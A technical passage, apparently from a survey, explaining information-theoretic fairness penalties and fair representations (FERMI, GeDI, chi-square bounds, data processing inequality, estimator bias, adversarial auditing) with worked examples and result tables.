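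Equal opportunity was harder to achieve than parity. Bringing gaps in true positive rates within 20 points took about 80 times as much fairness weight, and results remained weaker for non-white subgroups. The smallest subgroup has only about 680 people in the training data. If high incomes were as common in this subgroup as in the whole dataset, about 170 of its members would count towards this penalty.

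When Monnier and colleagues equalized accuracy instead, the gaps in true positive rates widened. The unpenalized model's accuracy gaps were already within 20 points, so this penalty had little to correct. Two subgroups can have equal accuracy but very different true positive rates. Suppose 40 of 100 people in one subgroup have a high income, and 10 of 100 in another. A model that identifies 30 of the 40 and makes no other mistakes is right 90% of the time in the first subgroup. In the second, it can match this by predicting a low income for everyone. The true positive rates are then 75% and 0%.

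The second dataset, CelebA, contains 202,600 photographs of celebrities' faces. Monnier and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise blond, brown or black hair while penalising information about sex and the label "chubby". At the highest fairness weight, this information fell by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%, the largest loss in the experiment. This is good evidence that the penalty works with three classes and with attributes only implicit in an image.

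It is much weaker evidence about the smallest subgroup. Women without the "chubby" label outnumber those with it by hundreds to one, and each pass of training used 8,000 images. At 200 to one, at most 40 of these would show women with the label. Most batches of a few dozen images would contain none, so the subgroup would add nothing to the penalty in those batches.

### FERMI: a penalty that works with small batches

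Small batches cause a more basic problem for count-based penalties. A batch of one person contains only one group, so the estimated information is always zero and the penalty has no effect. Larger batches reduce the problem, but the average estimate across batches still differs from the value for the whole dataset, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

FERMI, the method of Lowy and colleagues, avoids this by penalising the chi-square divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that would hold under independence:

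χ² = Σ p(ŷ, a)² / [p(ŷ) p(a)] − 1

*f-FERM* (2023) places chi-square, also called exponential Rényi mutual information, in the same family as Shannon's mutual information. Each measure in the family averages a function f(t) of the ratio t = p(ŷ, a)/[p(ŷ)p(a)], using the probabilities that would hold under independence. The function t ln t gives mutual information, and (t − 1)² gives chi-square. Near t = 1, t ln t is approximately (t − 1) + (t − 1)²/2, and the first term averages to zero, so chi-square is about twice the mutual information when dependence is weak. For Model O, chi-square is 0.0144 and mutual information is 0.0072. When dependence is strong, chi-square can be a very loose upper bound on mutual information. If each of ten outputs corresponds to exactly one of ten equally sized groups, chi-square is 9 and mutual information is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

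Chi-square suits small batches because it contains a square where mutual information has a logarithm. For any x and any positive p,

x²/p = max over w of (2wx − w²p)

with the maximum at w = x/p. Applying this to every combination of prediction and subgroup, with x = p(ŷ, a)/√p(a) and p = p(ŷ), gives

χ² = max over W of Σ [2w(ŷ, a) p(ŷ, a)/√p(a) − w(ŷ, a)² p(ŷ)] − 1

where W is a table with one number for each combination. The subgroup shares p(a) don't depend on the model, so FERMI computes them once from the full dataset. For a fixed W, the rest is a plain average over people, and a random batch of any size estimates it without bias. Each training step adjusts the model to lower the total loss and adjusts W to raise the penalty. Even a batch of one person is useful, because W retains what earlier batches revealed about the other groups. *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*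 (2022) uses the same form to train with differential privacy, which limits what a model can disclose about any one person in its training data.

Lowy and colleagues prove that FERMI converges with any batch size. It needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁵ to reach a point where the gradient's expected size is at most ε, so halving ε can take 32 times as many evaluations. The proof assumes a smooth loss, at least one person in every subgroup, and a minimum overall probability for each possible prediction. Without the last assumption, the number of evaluations grows as 1/ε⁸. A second theorem extends the result to the whole population if the dataset is large enough, but does not specify how large. Neither theorem guarantees the best model, since the gradient can also be zero at a poor solution.

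The experiments support the argument about batches. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, FERMI performed almost as well with batches of four as with the full dataset. With batches of one, none of the competing methods, including the kernel method, beat a baseline that randomly replaces predictions with the majority label. FERMI's performance also dropped only slightly when Lowy and colleagues randomly deleted 90% of the entries for sex.

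In their largest test, which used up to 18 yes-or-no attributes from Communities and Crime, FERMI had the best trade-offs among the methods compared. The 18 attributes define 262,144 subgroups, but the dataset covers only about 2,000 US communities, so nearly all the subgroups are empty and many of the rest must be tiny. If each community were alone in its subgroup, parity would mean making the same prediction for all of them. The test shows that FERMI can run with a very large joint attribute, but not that it can protect each subgroup.

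### Maximal correlation and continuous attributes

All of these penalties sort people into groups, so a developer has to divide age or income into bands first, and the choice of bands can change the result. Maximal correlation avoids this. It is the highest correlation that any functions f and g can produce:

ρ(A, Ŷ) = max over f and g of corr(f(A), g(Ŷ))

Maximal correlation, like mutual information, is zero exactly when A and Ŷ are independent. Suppose a model favours people near the middle of the age range and rejects the young and the old equally often. Ordinary correlation with age may be zero, but maximal correlation detects the dependence because it also considers functions of age, such as distance from middle age. Chi-square equals the square of maximal correlation when there are two groups and two decisions, and is at least as large as that square when there are more groups or outcomes.

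Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*, adapt this idea to several attributes at once. Their indicator, generalized disparate impact (GeDI), transforms the attributes but not the prediction:

GeDI = max over f of cov(f(A), Ŷ) / σ(f(A))

where σ is the standard deviation. A neural network learns f, and it can take sex, race and exact age as inputs together. Because similar people share the same network, the method can draw on similar subgroups to estimate the outcomes of a rare one.

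The maximum has a simple form. The covariance of f(A) with the prediction equals its covariance with the average prediction for people who share the same attributes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is therefore largest when f(A) is that average. For discrete attributes this gives

GeDI = √(Σ pₐ(rₐ − r)²)

the standard deviation of the subgroups' acceptance rates. In the checkerboard with rates of 60% and 40%, GeDI is 0.10, so it detects the unfairness that separate checks miss. But a GeDI of zero guarantees only equal averages. That is enough for parity in yes-or-no decisions, whereas continuous scores could still be more spread out in one group than in another.

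Giuliani and Lombardi criticise an older measure for letting developers disregard very small groups, but their own indicator also weights subgroups by size. A 40-point gap gives a GeDI of 0.20 when it is between two halves of a population, but only 0.04 in the example with the 1% subgroup. Pooling similar subgroups may improve the estimate for rare ones, but it does not give them more weight.

To test GeDI, Giuliani and Lombardi trained models under a constraint that reduced it to 20% of its value in the original data. They did the same with two measures that list every subgroup: the largest log ratio between two subgroups' rates, and the largest deviation from the overall rate multiplied by the subgroup's share. On unseen data from Adult, with sex and race as the attributes, they measured what remained of each quantity, as a percentage of its original value:

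| Constraint in training | GeDI | Log ratio | Weighted deviation | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 116% | 100% | 0.104 |
| GeDI | 19% | 26% | 18% | 0.109 |
| Log ratio | 41% | 34% | 42% | 0.106 |
| Weighted deviation | 31% | 48% | 17% | 0.109 |

Constraining GeDI limited the other two measures much better than constraining either of them limited GeDI or the other. But training with the GeDI constraint took more than twice as long and gave the highest prediction loss on all three datasets in this comparison, though sometimes by a tiny margin. A 20% target may be stricter for GeDI than for the other measures, which would explain part of its advantage.

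With exact age added on Adult, a single network for all the attributes reduced GeDI to 25% of its original value on unseen data. Using a separate network for each attribute reduced it only to 38% and took almost four times as long. The method generalized poorly when data was scarce. On a dataset of 649 students, GeDI fell to 11% of its original value in training but only to 65% on unseen students.

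### Random labels as a proxy

In *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022) try to reduce mutual information without estimating it. They add artificial records that keep a person's sex, race or both, mark every other feature as missing, and carry a random label. The random labels train the model not to predict from sensitive attributes alone. A weight α sets how much errors on these records count.

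This penalty is only loosely related to how much the model's predictions reveal about sex and race. A model that ignores both attributes, and gives a score of 0.5 when everything else is missing, minimizes the penalty even if other inputs reveal them. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report that the artificial records reduced the mutual information between race and the label from 0.023 to 0.005 on law school data, but adding records with random labels to any dataset weakens the relationship between an attribute and the label.

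The results for predictions are more encouraging. On the same data, the original model's true positive rate for passing the bar exam was 96% for white men and 77% for Black women. Deleting sex and race left the rate for white men at 96% and raised the rate for Black women to 83%. The new method changed the rates to 94% and 90%, with the same accuracy of 86%. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also compared it with an adversarial version of Cho, Hwang and Suh's mutual-information method, adapted to several attributes. The new method was more accurate when the gap was above about 20 points and similarly accurate when the gap was smaller.

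### Comparing the penalties

An estimate of dependence that can only be too low may make a model look fairer than it is, as a poor adversary does in adversarial debiasing. Count-based estimates are usually too high when subgroups are small.

| Method | Quantity penalised | How the method estimates it | Estimate compared with the true value | Sensitive attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice Remover | Mutual information | Average probabilities in each group | No bound; usually too high for small groups | Discrete, with few values |
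| Adversarial mutual information | Mutual information | Adversary | Lower bound, apart from sampling error | Discrete |
| Kernel density method | Sum of gaps in decision rates | Smoothed threshold | No bound; usually too high for small groups | Discrete |
| MIFair | Mutual information with the chosen benefit | Fractional counts in each batch | No bound; usually too high for small groups, but zero for a batch of one | Discrete, combined into a joint attribute |
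| FERMI | Chi-square divergence | Table W, updated at each step | Lower bound on the dataset's chi-square, which is itself an upper bound on its mutual information | Discrete, combined into a joint attribute |
| GeDI | Standard deviation of average predictions | Neural network | Lower bound, apart from sampling error | Discrete and continuous |
| Random labels | Errors on artificial records | Directly from those records | Does not estimate dependence | Any that the model takes as inputs |

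## Limiting what a representation reveals

A statistics office or hospital that shares data often doesn't know what others will predict from them, so it cannot penalise the predictions, but it can limit what the data reveal. A model called an encoder turns each person's record X into a list of numbers Z, the representation, and anyone may then train a classifier on Z. If Z carries little information about the joint attribute A, so does every prediction made from Z alone.

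### The data processing inequality

The argument that applied to InfoFair's features applies to any representation. If a classifier computes its prediction Ŷ from Z, perhaps with some random noise of its own, then I(Ŷ; A | Z) = 0. The chain rule gives

I(Z, Ŷ; A) = I(Z; A) + I(Ŷ; A | Z) = I(Ŷ; A) + I(Z; A | Ŷ)

Since I(Z; A | Ŷ) cannot be negative,

I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(Z; A)

This is the data processing inequality. It applies to every classifier that uses only Z, including one built to discriminate. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (Kairouz, Liao and colleagues, 2019) uses it to prove the special case of zero information: if a representation satisfies parity, so does any algorithm that acts on it.

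The guarantee lapses if the classifier also sees other inputs W. The limit then becomes

I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(Z; A) + I(W; A | Z)

If W includes the attribute itself, the right-hand side is H(A), which sets no limit. An employer could then ignore Z and accept only men. Inputs that look harmless can have the same effect. Suppose an encoder tosses a fair coin for each person and records their true sex on heads and the opposite sex on tails. Neither the record nor the coin toss alone reveals anything about a person's sex, but together they reveal it exactly.

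Error rates can differ between groups even when the representation Z contains no information about the group A, as in the 45% selection. Preventing this requires limiting I(Z; A | Y), which means the encoder's designer must know the task, as Kairouz and colleagues note.

### A cap on sensitive information

In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, Jiaming Song and colleagues assume that the task is unknown. They count as useful everything Z says about the record beyond what the attribute already says:

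maximise I(X; Z | A) subject to I(Z; A) < ε

Rewarding I(X; Z) instead would encourage the encoder to keep parts of the record that give away A.

Neither quantity is practical to compute for a neural network during training, so Song and colleagues replace both with bounds. For the useful information they train a decoder, a model p(x | z, a) that tries to reconstruct the record from the representation and the attribute:

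I(X; Z | A) ≥ H(X | A) + E[ln p(x | z, a)]

The gap between the two sides is an average divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's, so better reconstruction makes the bound tighter.

For the sensitive information they offer two limits. One compares the encoder's distribution q(z | x, a) for each person with a fixed reference distribution p(z), such as a standard normal:

I(Z; A) ≤ I(Z; X, A) ≤ E[D(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z))] = C₁

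This always holds, but I(Z; X, A) is the sum of the sensitive and the useful information, so a cap on C₁ restricts both. In one set of experiments on the Adult dataset, the useful information was 100 to 160 times the sensitive information, so C₁ was a very loose bound on the sensitive information.

The alternative uses an adversary q(a | z):

C₂ = E[ln q(a | z) − ln p(a)]

When p(a) is set to each subgroup's share of the data, C₂ is the same quantity that adversarial debiasing uses, a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the sensitive attributes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C₂ therefore guarantees fairness only if the adversary is optimal.

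Training minimises the reconstruction loss plus λ₁(C₁ − ε₁) + λ₂(C₂ − ε₂), while the adversary is trained to raise C₂. Each weight λᵢ rises as long as Cᵢ exceeds its cap εᵢ. Methods with fixed weights need repeated trials to find weights that meet a given cap. Song and colleagues prove that their formulation has the same optimum as the capped problem if the optimiser can choose any probability distributions. The proof does not extend to optimising the parameters of a neural network.

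The caps worked in practice. With a cap of 0.10 on the Adult dataset, the estimated sensitive information ranged from 0.06 to 0.10, depending on how often the adversary trained. One run also kept more useful information than a search over 25 fixed settings.

However, a cap of 0.1 nats guarantees little. About a third of the people in the Adult dataset are women, so the cap still permits a parity gap of 47 percentage points. One experiment capped information for parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity at 0.1 each. A logistic regression on the representation had a parity gap of only 5.7 points, but another classifier might have had a larger one.

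The estimates in that experiment are also slightly inconsistent. C₁ should be at least as large as the sum of useful information (9.94) and sensitive information (0.08), but it is 9.95 and the sum is 10.02. The discrepancy of 0.07 is almost as large as the sensitive information, though it may come mainly from the much larger estimate of useful information.

### A limit on the gap of every later classifier

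Gupta and colleagues point out that the data processing inequality limits information but says nothing directly about rates. Their theorem supplies the link. For two groups, one with share π of the population, let Δ be the parity gap of any classifier that uses only Z. Then

I(Z; A) ≥ (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ)

where f(v) is the larger of v²/2 + v⁴/36 + v⁶/288 and ln[(2 + v)/(2 − v)] − 2v/(2 + v).

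The proof uses the fact that a classifier accepts each value of Z with the same probability for both groups. Its acceptance rates for the two groups can therefore differ only as much as their distributions of Z differ, and the divergences that make up I(Z; A) limit that difference. When I(Z; A) is small, the resulting upper bound on the gap in acceptance rates is about twice as large as the elementary bound.

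Gupta and colleagues assume that the task is known and maximise

I(Y; Z | A) − β I(Z; A)

The useful term is conditioned on the sensitive attribute A, giving I(Y; Z | A), because the label Y often depends on A. When it does, rewarding I(Y; Z) would train the encoder to keep in the representation Z some of the information about A that the penalty is meant to remove. On the Adult dataset, the conditional version reduced the parity gap with a much smaller loss of accuracy than the unconditional version.

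To bound the penalty without an adversary, they use the fact that the encoder computes Z from X and independent noise. The attribute therefore adds nothing about Z once X is given, and the chain rule yields

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A)

An upper bound on I(Z; X) and a lower bound on I(Z; X | A) together give an upper bound on I(Z; A). Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, had already bounded I(Z; A) from above, using a decoder to reconstruct the record. Gupta and colleagues replace the decoder with a contrastive estimate. A network gives a score s(z, x, a) to how well a representation matches a record, and

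I(Z; X | A) ≥ E ln [ e^s(z, x, a) / ((1/M) Σⱼ e^s(zⱼ, x, a)) ]

where z₁ to z_M are the representations of M people from the same group, including the person in question. The estimate is high if the network can pick out the person's own representation from the rest. It never has to reconstruct the record, which can be difficult and wastes capacity on irrelevant details.

In the main experiments, Gupta and colleagues doubled the term I(Z; X | A) because this worked better. The penalty then becomes I(Z; A) − I(Z; X | A), which is not an upper bound on the sensitive information, so training no longer keeps such a bound low. The theorem still applies to however much sensitive information the finished representation carries.

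They tested the method on Adult, with sex as the attribute, and on Heritage Health, which has about 51,000 patients. There the task is to predict an indicator of ten-year survival, and the attribute is age, in nine bands. For each representation they trained new classifiers five times and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap. The score below summarises which combinations of accuracy and gap a method can achieve on Adult, with 1 as the maximum:

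| Method | Logistic regression | Network with one hidden layer | Network with two hidden layers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.309 | 0.307 | 0.246 | 0.303 |
| Song and colleagues, fixed weights | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.189 | 0.231 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.192 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.166 |
| LAFTR (adversarial) | 0.235 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.089 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.025 |

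On Heritage Health, the new method scored 0.319 with a one-layer network, and the next best scored 0.202. Scores also depend on the later classifier. LAFTR ranked second with logistic regression but lost more than 60% of its score with a random forest, which can find patterns that LAFTR's adversary missed.

Gupta and colleagues found the same weakness in two other sets of adversarial representations. A network trained to predict sex from these representations did no better than always guessing the majority. After the researchers rescaled each number in the representations to have mean zero and standard deviation one, the same kind of network could predict sex easily. Rescaling is reversible and cannot add information, so the original representations must have contained information about sex. Failure to predict an attribute from a representation is therefore weak evidence that the representation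 is fair.

### The conditional fairness bottleneck

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, remove irrelevant information as well as sensitive information. Their conditional fairness bottleneck is the problem

minimise I(Z; A) + I(X; Z | A, Y) subject to I(Y; Z | A) ≥ r

Since Z depends on A and Y only through X, the chain rule turns the sum into I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z | A). Training can therefore minimise

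I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z | A), with β ≥ 1

This formula has no separate term for sensitive information. The method works because the decoder that predicts Y receives A as an extra input during training. The formula penalizes all information the encoder keeps about X, so storing A would add to the penalty without helping the decoder, which already has A.

The data processing inequality does not cover that decoder or the predictor that Gupta and colleagues train alongside their encoder, so in both cases the user has to train a new classifier on Z alone. The bottleneck also has no cap on I(Z; A), so the developer finds out how much the representation reveals only after choosing β.

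Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compared the bottleneck on Adult with LFR, the older method that replaces people's data with prototypes. With logistic regression as the later classifier, LFR's discrimination score was slightly lower than the bottleneck's, at 0.07 against 0.08. With a random forest, LFR's score rose to 0.16 while the bottleneck's stayed at 0.08. A random forest could also recover sex with 98% accuracy from LFR's representation, compared with 62% from the bottleneck's.

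*FUNCK* (Machado de Freitas and Geiger, 2022) places the bottleneck in a family of related objectives and adds one that rewards information about both X and Y, given A. At one setting, this new objective matches, up to a scaling factor, the one Gupta and colleagues had already optimised by doubling their contrastive term. Machado de Freitas and Geiger trained over 6,000 models on four datasets, the smallest with about 6,000 people. They could not learn useful representations from smaller datasets, such as a German credit dataset with 1,000 people.

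### How much a fair representation can keep

Theorists study what any encoder could achieve under a given limit. Zamani, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Skoglund (2024), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness*, required perfect parity, I(Z; A) = 0. This can make a representation useless. Suppose a quarter of applicants lack a certificate, and women make up 27.5% of those without it and 32% of those with it. An encoder sees only whether a person has the certificate. If Z reveals nothing about sex, the share of women must be the same at every value of Z. That share depends only on the proportion of people with that value who lack the certificate, so this proportion must also be the same at every value. Z then carries no information about certificates or anything they could help to predict.

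Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, therefore allow some leakage:

maximise I(Z; Y) subject to I(Z; A) ≤ ε and I(Z; X) ≤ r

The limit r forces the encoder to compress the record. A short calculation shows what leakage can buy:

I(Z; Y) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; Y | A) − I(Z; A | Y) ≤ ε + H(Y | A)

Each additional nat of permitted leakage raises this upper bound on useful information by one nat. Replacing A with X in the same argument gives a second upper bound, r + H(Y | X).

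Zamani, Changizi and colleagues show what is achievable by constructing representations. They first build a variable that shares exactly ε nats of information with A and, combined with A, determines X. If this variable reveals too much about X, they replace it with a constant for a random selection of people. They then add a component that is independent of the earlier variables and supplies the remaining information about Y. If the label determines the attribute and r is large enough, the resulting representation reaches the upper bound ε + H(Y | A), so it is optimal.

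The encoder in these constructions takes A and Y as input along with X. A model that has to predict Y for new applicants can encode only X. By the data processing inequality, its representation can carry no more information about Y than X does, so it may carry much less than the constructed representations do.

### Limits on each output and on each attribute value

The point-wise constraint of Zamani and colleagues, which limits each value z of the representation separately, applies to an encoder that sees only X. How well it protects a rare subgroup depends on how it combines the subgroups, and the paper uses two different formulas. The definition is

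Σₐ [p(a | z)/p(a) − 1]² ≤ ε²

By Bayes' rule, p(a | z)/p(a) equals p(z | a)/p(z), the rate at which subgroup a receives output z divided by the overall rate. No term in the sum can exceed ε², so every subgroup's rate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the overall rate, however small the subgroup. The derivation, however, uses the weaker condition

Σₐ p(a) [p(a | z)/p(a) − 1]² ≤ ε²

which is the chi-square limit and weights each subgroup by its share. In the rare-subgroup example, the 1% subgroup's acceptance rate is 80% below the overall rate. For acceptance, the unweighted formula requires ε to be at least 0.80, but the weighted one requires only 0.08. A limit of ε = 0.1 would therefore forbid this model under the definition and permit it under the condition in the derivation.

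Because of this difference, the representation recommended in the paper's numerical example, where the groups make up 31% and 69% of the population, exceeds the definition's limit by 64%. Anyone who wants the stronger protection would have to solve the problem again with the unweighted formula.

The solution method assumes that ε is small. When two distributions are close, the divergence between them is approximately half the chi-square divergence, so both the useful information and the compression limit become quadratic. The problem is then to find the small shift in the attribute's distribution that gives the most information about Y. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, finds the direction of this shift. The resulting representation has two equally likely values, which shift the distribution in opposite directions.

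Zamani and colleagues' example has the same proportions as the certificate case and adds a label that is positive for 25% of people without the certificate and 40% of people with it. The approximation gives about 5.13ε² nats of useful information, or 0.0128 nats at ε = 0.05, the largest value they tested. The data processing inequality rules out 0.0128 nats, because the certificate itself carries only 0.0095 nats about the label. Above ε = 0.024, the recommended representation would need a negative probability. For small ε, the approximation is close to the exact optimum, but there is little useful information to gain.

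### Several attributes in theory and in tests

Nothing in the data processing inequality restricts A to a single attribute, and a cap on the joint attribute also covers checkerboard patterns, which separate caps would miss. The methods differ in how far their experiments go beyond one attribute:

| Work | Attributes the formulation allows | Attributes in the experiments or examples |
|---|---|---|
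| Song and colleagues | Any joint attribute | Sex; age above a threshold; age and sex together |
| Gupta and colleagues | Any discrete joint attribute | Sex; nine age bands |
| Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues | Any joint attribute | Sex; the colour of a handwritten digit |
| Machado de Freitas and Geiger | Any joint attribute | One yes-or-no attribute per dataset |
| Zamani, Changizi and colleagues | Any discrete joint attribute | An artificial attribute with three values |
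| Zamani and colleagues, point-wise | A joint attribute with as many values as the data X | An artificial attribute with two values |

Kairouz and colleagues also let the attribute stand for several features and report that their adversarial method can hide more than one at once.

Song and colleagues' test used 18 subgroups defined by age and sex, but they didn't report parity gaps because they considered the measure defined only for two groups. The sensitive information was between 0.17 and 0.28. At least one of the 18 subgroups must make up no more than 1/18 of the population, and for a subgroup that small, even 0.17, in either nats or bits, doesn't rule out any acceptance rate.

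Gupta and colleagues' theorem covers any number of groups, but their contrastive estimate needs several people from the same subgroup in each batch. A batch of 100 contains on average one member of a 1% subgroup. When a subgroup has only one member in the batch (M = 1), the fraction in the estimate is always 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the penalty counts all the information the representation contains about that person as potentially sensitive. The encoder may then discard more useful information about small subgroups than about large ones. Gupta and colleagues did not examine this in their experiments on sex and age bands.

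The guarantees of Zamani, Changizi and colleagues also become uninformative with many subgroups. When the compression constraint is loose, their main guarantee is that some representation carries at least H(Y) − H(A) + ε nats of information about the label. For a yes-or-no label, H(Y) is at most 0.69 nats, while H(A) is 3.69 nats for 40 equal subgroups. This lower bound is then negative for small ε, as are the paper's other lower bounds. A useful representation may still exist, but these bounds don't prove it.

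## Estimating the information from finite data

The bounds on parity gaps apply to the true mutual information in the population, which developers and auditors have to estimate from a sample. The estimate can fall below a limit that the true value exceeds. A model can also look fairer on its training data than it is on new people.

### Why counting overestimates

Suppose a model accepts every subgroup at the same rate, so the true information is zero. In a sample, the subgroups' acceptance rates still differ by chance. The plug-in estimate, which puts observed frequencies into the formula, counts these differences as dependence.

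The average size of the error follows from the chi-square approximation. For small differences,

Î ≈ Σ (nₐ/n)(r̂ₐ − r̂)² / [2r(1 − r)]

where n is the sample size, nₐ is the number of people in subgroup a, and r̂ₐ and r̂ are the observed rates. If the true rates are equal, the average of (r̂ₐ − r̂)² is r(1 − r)(1/nₐ − 1/n). Each subgroup then contributes (1 − nₐ/n)/(2n), and adding up all k subgroups gives

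average estimate ≈ (k − 1)/(2n)

With m possible outcomes instead of two, the result is (k − 1)(m − 1)/(2n). For yes-or-no decisions:

| Subgroups | People | Average estimate when the true information is zero (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0137 |
| 8 | 11,306 | 0.0003 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.0095 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.0010 |

With 20 subgroups and 1,000 people, the estimated information for a perfectly fair model is higher on average than Model O's true information of 0.0072 nats. Monnier and colleagues report 0.0037 nats for their unpenalised model on Adult with eight subgroups. In a batch of 256 people with the same number of subgroups, the estimate for a perfectly fair model would average almost four times that. Their figure contains little of this bias because their test set has 11,306 people.

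The bias matters most when the guarantee must be strict. Keeping a subgroup that makes up 1% of the population within 5 percentage points of the overall rate requires limiting the information to 0.00005 nats. With 20 subgroups, the bias alone is that large even in a sample of 190,000 people.

An auditor can subtract the expected bias from the plug-in estimate, but the formula for that bias fails when subgroups are tiny. If everyone in the sample is alone in their subgroup, the estimate equals the entropy of the decisions, which is 0.693 nats at a 50% acceptance rate, while the formula predicts a bias of just under 0.5 nats. A safer approach is to shuffle the attribute values among the people many times and recalculate the information each time. Shuffling breaks any real link between the attributes and the decisions, so the recalculated values show how much information would appear by chance.

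A plug-in estimate is too high on average, but a single estimate can be too low. In a sample of 100 men and 100 women, the standard error of Model O's 12-point gap is about 7 points. In about one in seven such samples, the observed gap would be below 5 points, and the estimate would be less than a fifth of the true information.

### Averaging probabilities instead of decisions

During training, MIFair averages the model's probabilities, which vary less than yes-or-no decisions do. If the probabilities have mean r and variance v, the bias becomes

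(k − 1)/(2n) × v/[r(1 − r)]

For decisions, v equals r(1 − r) and the last factor is 1, which gives a bias of 0.0137 nats for eight subgroups in a batch of 256. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the factor is 1/3 and the bias falls to 0.0046 nats. If they all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the bias falls to 0.0002 nats.

During training, a model can therefore lower the penalty in small batches by moving all its probabilities closer to their average, which may leave every decision unchanged. Doing so lowers the penalty less in large batches. Monnier and colleagues chose counts over adversaries and similar estimators partly because those estimators give a lower bound, which can underestimate the information.

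### Why an adversary underestimates

An adversary gives only a lower bound on the information, so its failure to guess the attribute proves very little.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on Twitter messages. They trained an encoder to represent each message for a simple task, such as predicting whether its sentiment was positive, while training an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age from the representation. The groups were equal in size, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there.

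They then froze the encoder and trained a new network on its representations. The new network had the same architecture as the adversary, but it did better every time. Because the groups are equal in size, its accuracy also determines the parity gap that its guesses would produce if someone used them as decisions:

| Task | Attribute | Accuracy without adversarial training | Accuracy after adversarial training | Parity gap after adversarial training |
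|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
| Whether the message mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
| Whether the message mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Whether the message mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

The gap in the first row is as large as Model O's, although the adversary's accuracy was only 49%. The new network's accuracy rose to 59.7% on messages the encoder had never seen. Adversarial training barely reduced the leak for gender and age.

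Making the adversary stronger did not reliably solve the problem. For sentiment and race, giving it more hidden units did not help, while using five adversaries at once lowered the new network's accuracy to 54.8%. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn its main task. Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out overfitting, since a new network could recover the attributes even from the encoder's training messages. Rare words seem to be part of the cause, because messages whose writers' race remained easy to guess contained rarer words.

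The race labels probably made the leak larger than it would be elsewhere. An earlier project had inferred them from authors' locations and wording, and the experiment used only the labels with the highest confidence.

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, found a much bigger discrepancy on artificial data. One dataset consists of two spiral-shaped clouds of points, one for each group, and the other of simple images whose shape is the sensitive attribute. They compared the parity gap found by the auditor used in training with the gap found by a new network:

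| Data | Training method | Gap found in training | Gap found by a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | Adversary | 5 points | 79 points |
| Spirals | Added noise | 8 points | 13 points |
| Images | Adversary | 2 points | 54 points |
| Images | Added noise | 14 points | 20 points |

These figures are medians of 100 simulations. The paper's own method, which adds random noise to the representation, gave much more reliable figures. But on the spirals it made the original points far harder to reconstruct, with an error of 1.19 against 0.09 for the adversarial method.

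### When a sample can certify a representation

The noise is there because some representations are too complex to certify from any sample. Gitiaux and Rangwala want a certificate that covers every later classifier. Let Δ* be the largest parity gap that any classifier could produce from the representation Z. An auditor estimates Δ* by training a classifier on n people and measuring its gap. The estimate's accuracy depends on the chi-square information between a person's record X and Z.

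If an encoder uses no randomness and has K possible outputs, this information is K − 1, however rare some of the outputs are. Now suppose someone tosses a coin for each output and assigns everyone who receives it to the group that the coin picks. The output then reveals the group exactly, so Δ* is 100 points. But an auditor can only guess the group for outputs that are missing from the sample. If all outputs are equally common, a new person has a missing output with probability

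(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

and on average the auditor's gap falls short of Δ* by at least this much. For 1,000 people, the shortfall is negligible with 100 outputs, at least 37 points with 1,000 and at least 90 points with 10,000. Most neural encoders produce continuous numbers and so have infinitely many possible outputs. For them, no sample size is enough for every possible population. The proof covers encoders without randomness, and Gitiaux and Rangwala conjecture that the result holds for the rest.

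In the other direction, finite chi-square information is enough. With χ₀² and χ₁² as its values within the two groups, and n₀ and n₁ as the numbers of people, some auditor has an average error of at most

2√(χ₀²/n₀) + 2√(χ₁²/n₁)

This can still require a great deal of data. If an encoder has 101 possible outputs in each group, both chi-square values are 100, and guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points takes 640,000 people per group.

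Gitiaux and Rangwala argue that finite Shannon information would not be enough. In their example, output i has probability 1/[i(i + 1)] and a coin flip again decides its group, so the Shannon information is finite but the chi-square information is infinite. Their conclusion that no auditor could find any gap from a finite sample is too strong, because half of all people receive the first output, and after 1,000 people only about 3% of new people have an output that the auditor hasn't seen. The impossibility result concerns the worst-case population, such as one spread evenly over far more outputs than there are people in the sample.

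Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in Z keeps the chi-square information below exp(L²/σ²), where L is the length of the longest representation before the noise. The auditor's average error is then at most

2 exp(L²/(2σ²)) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

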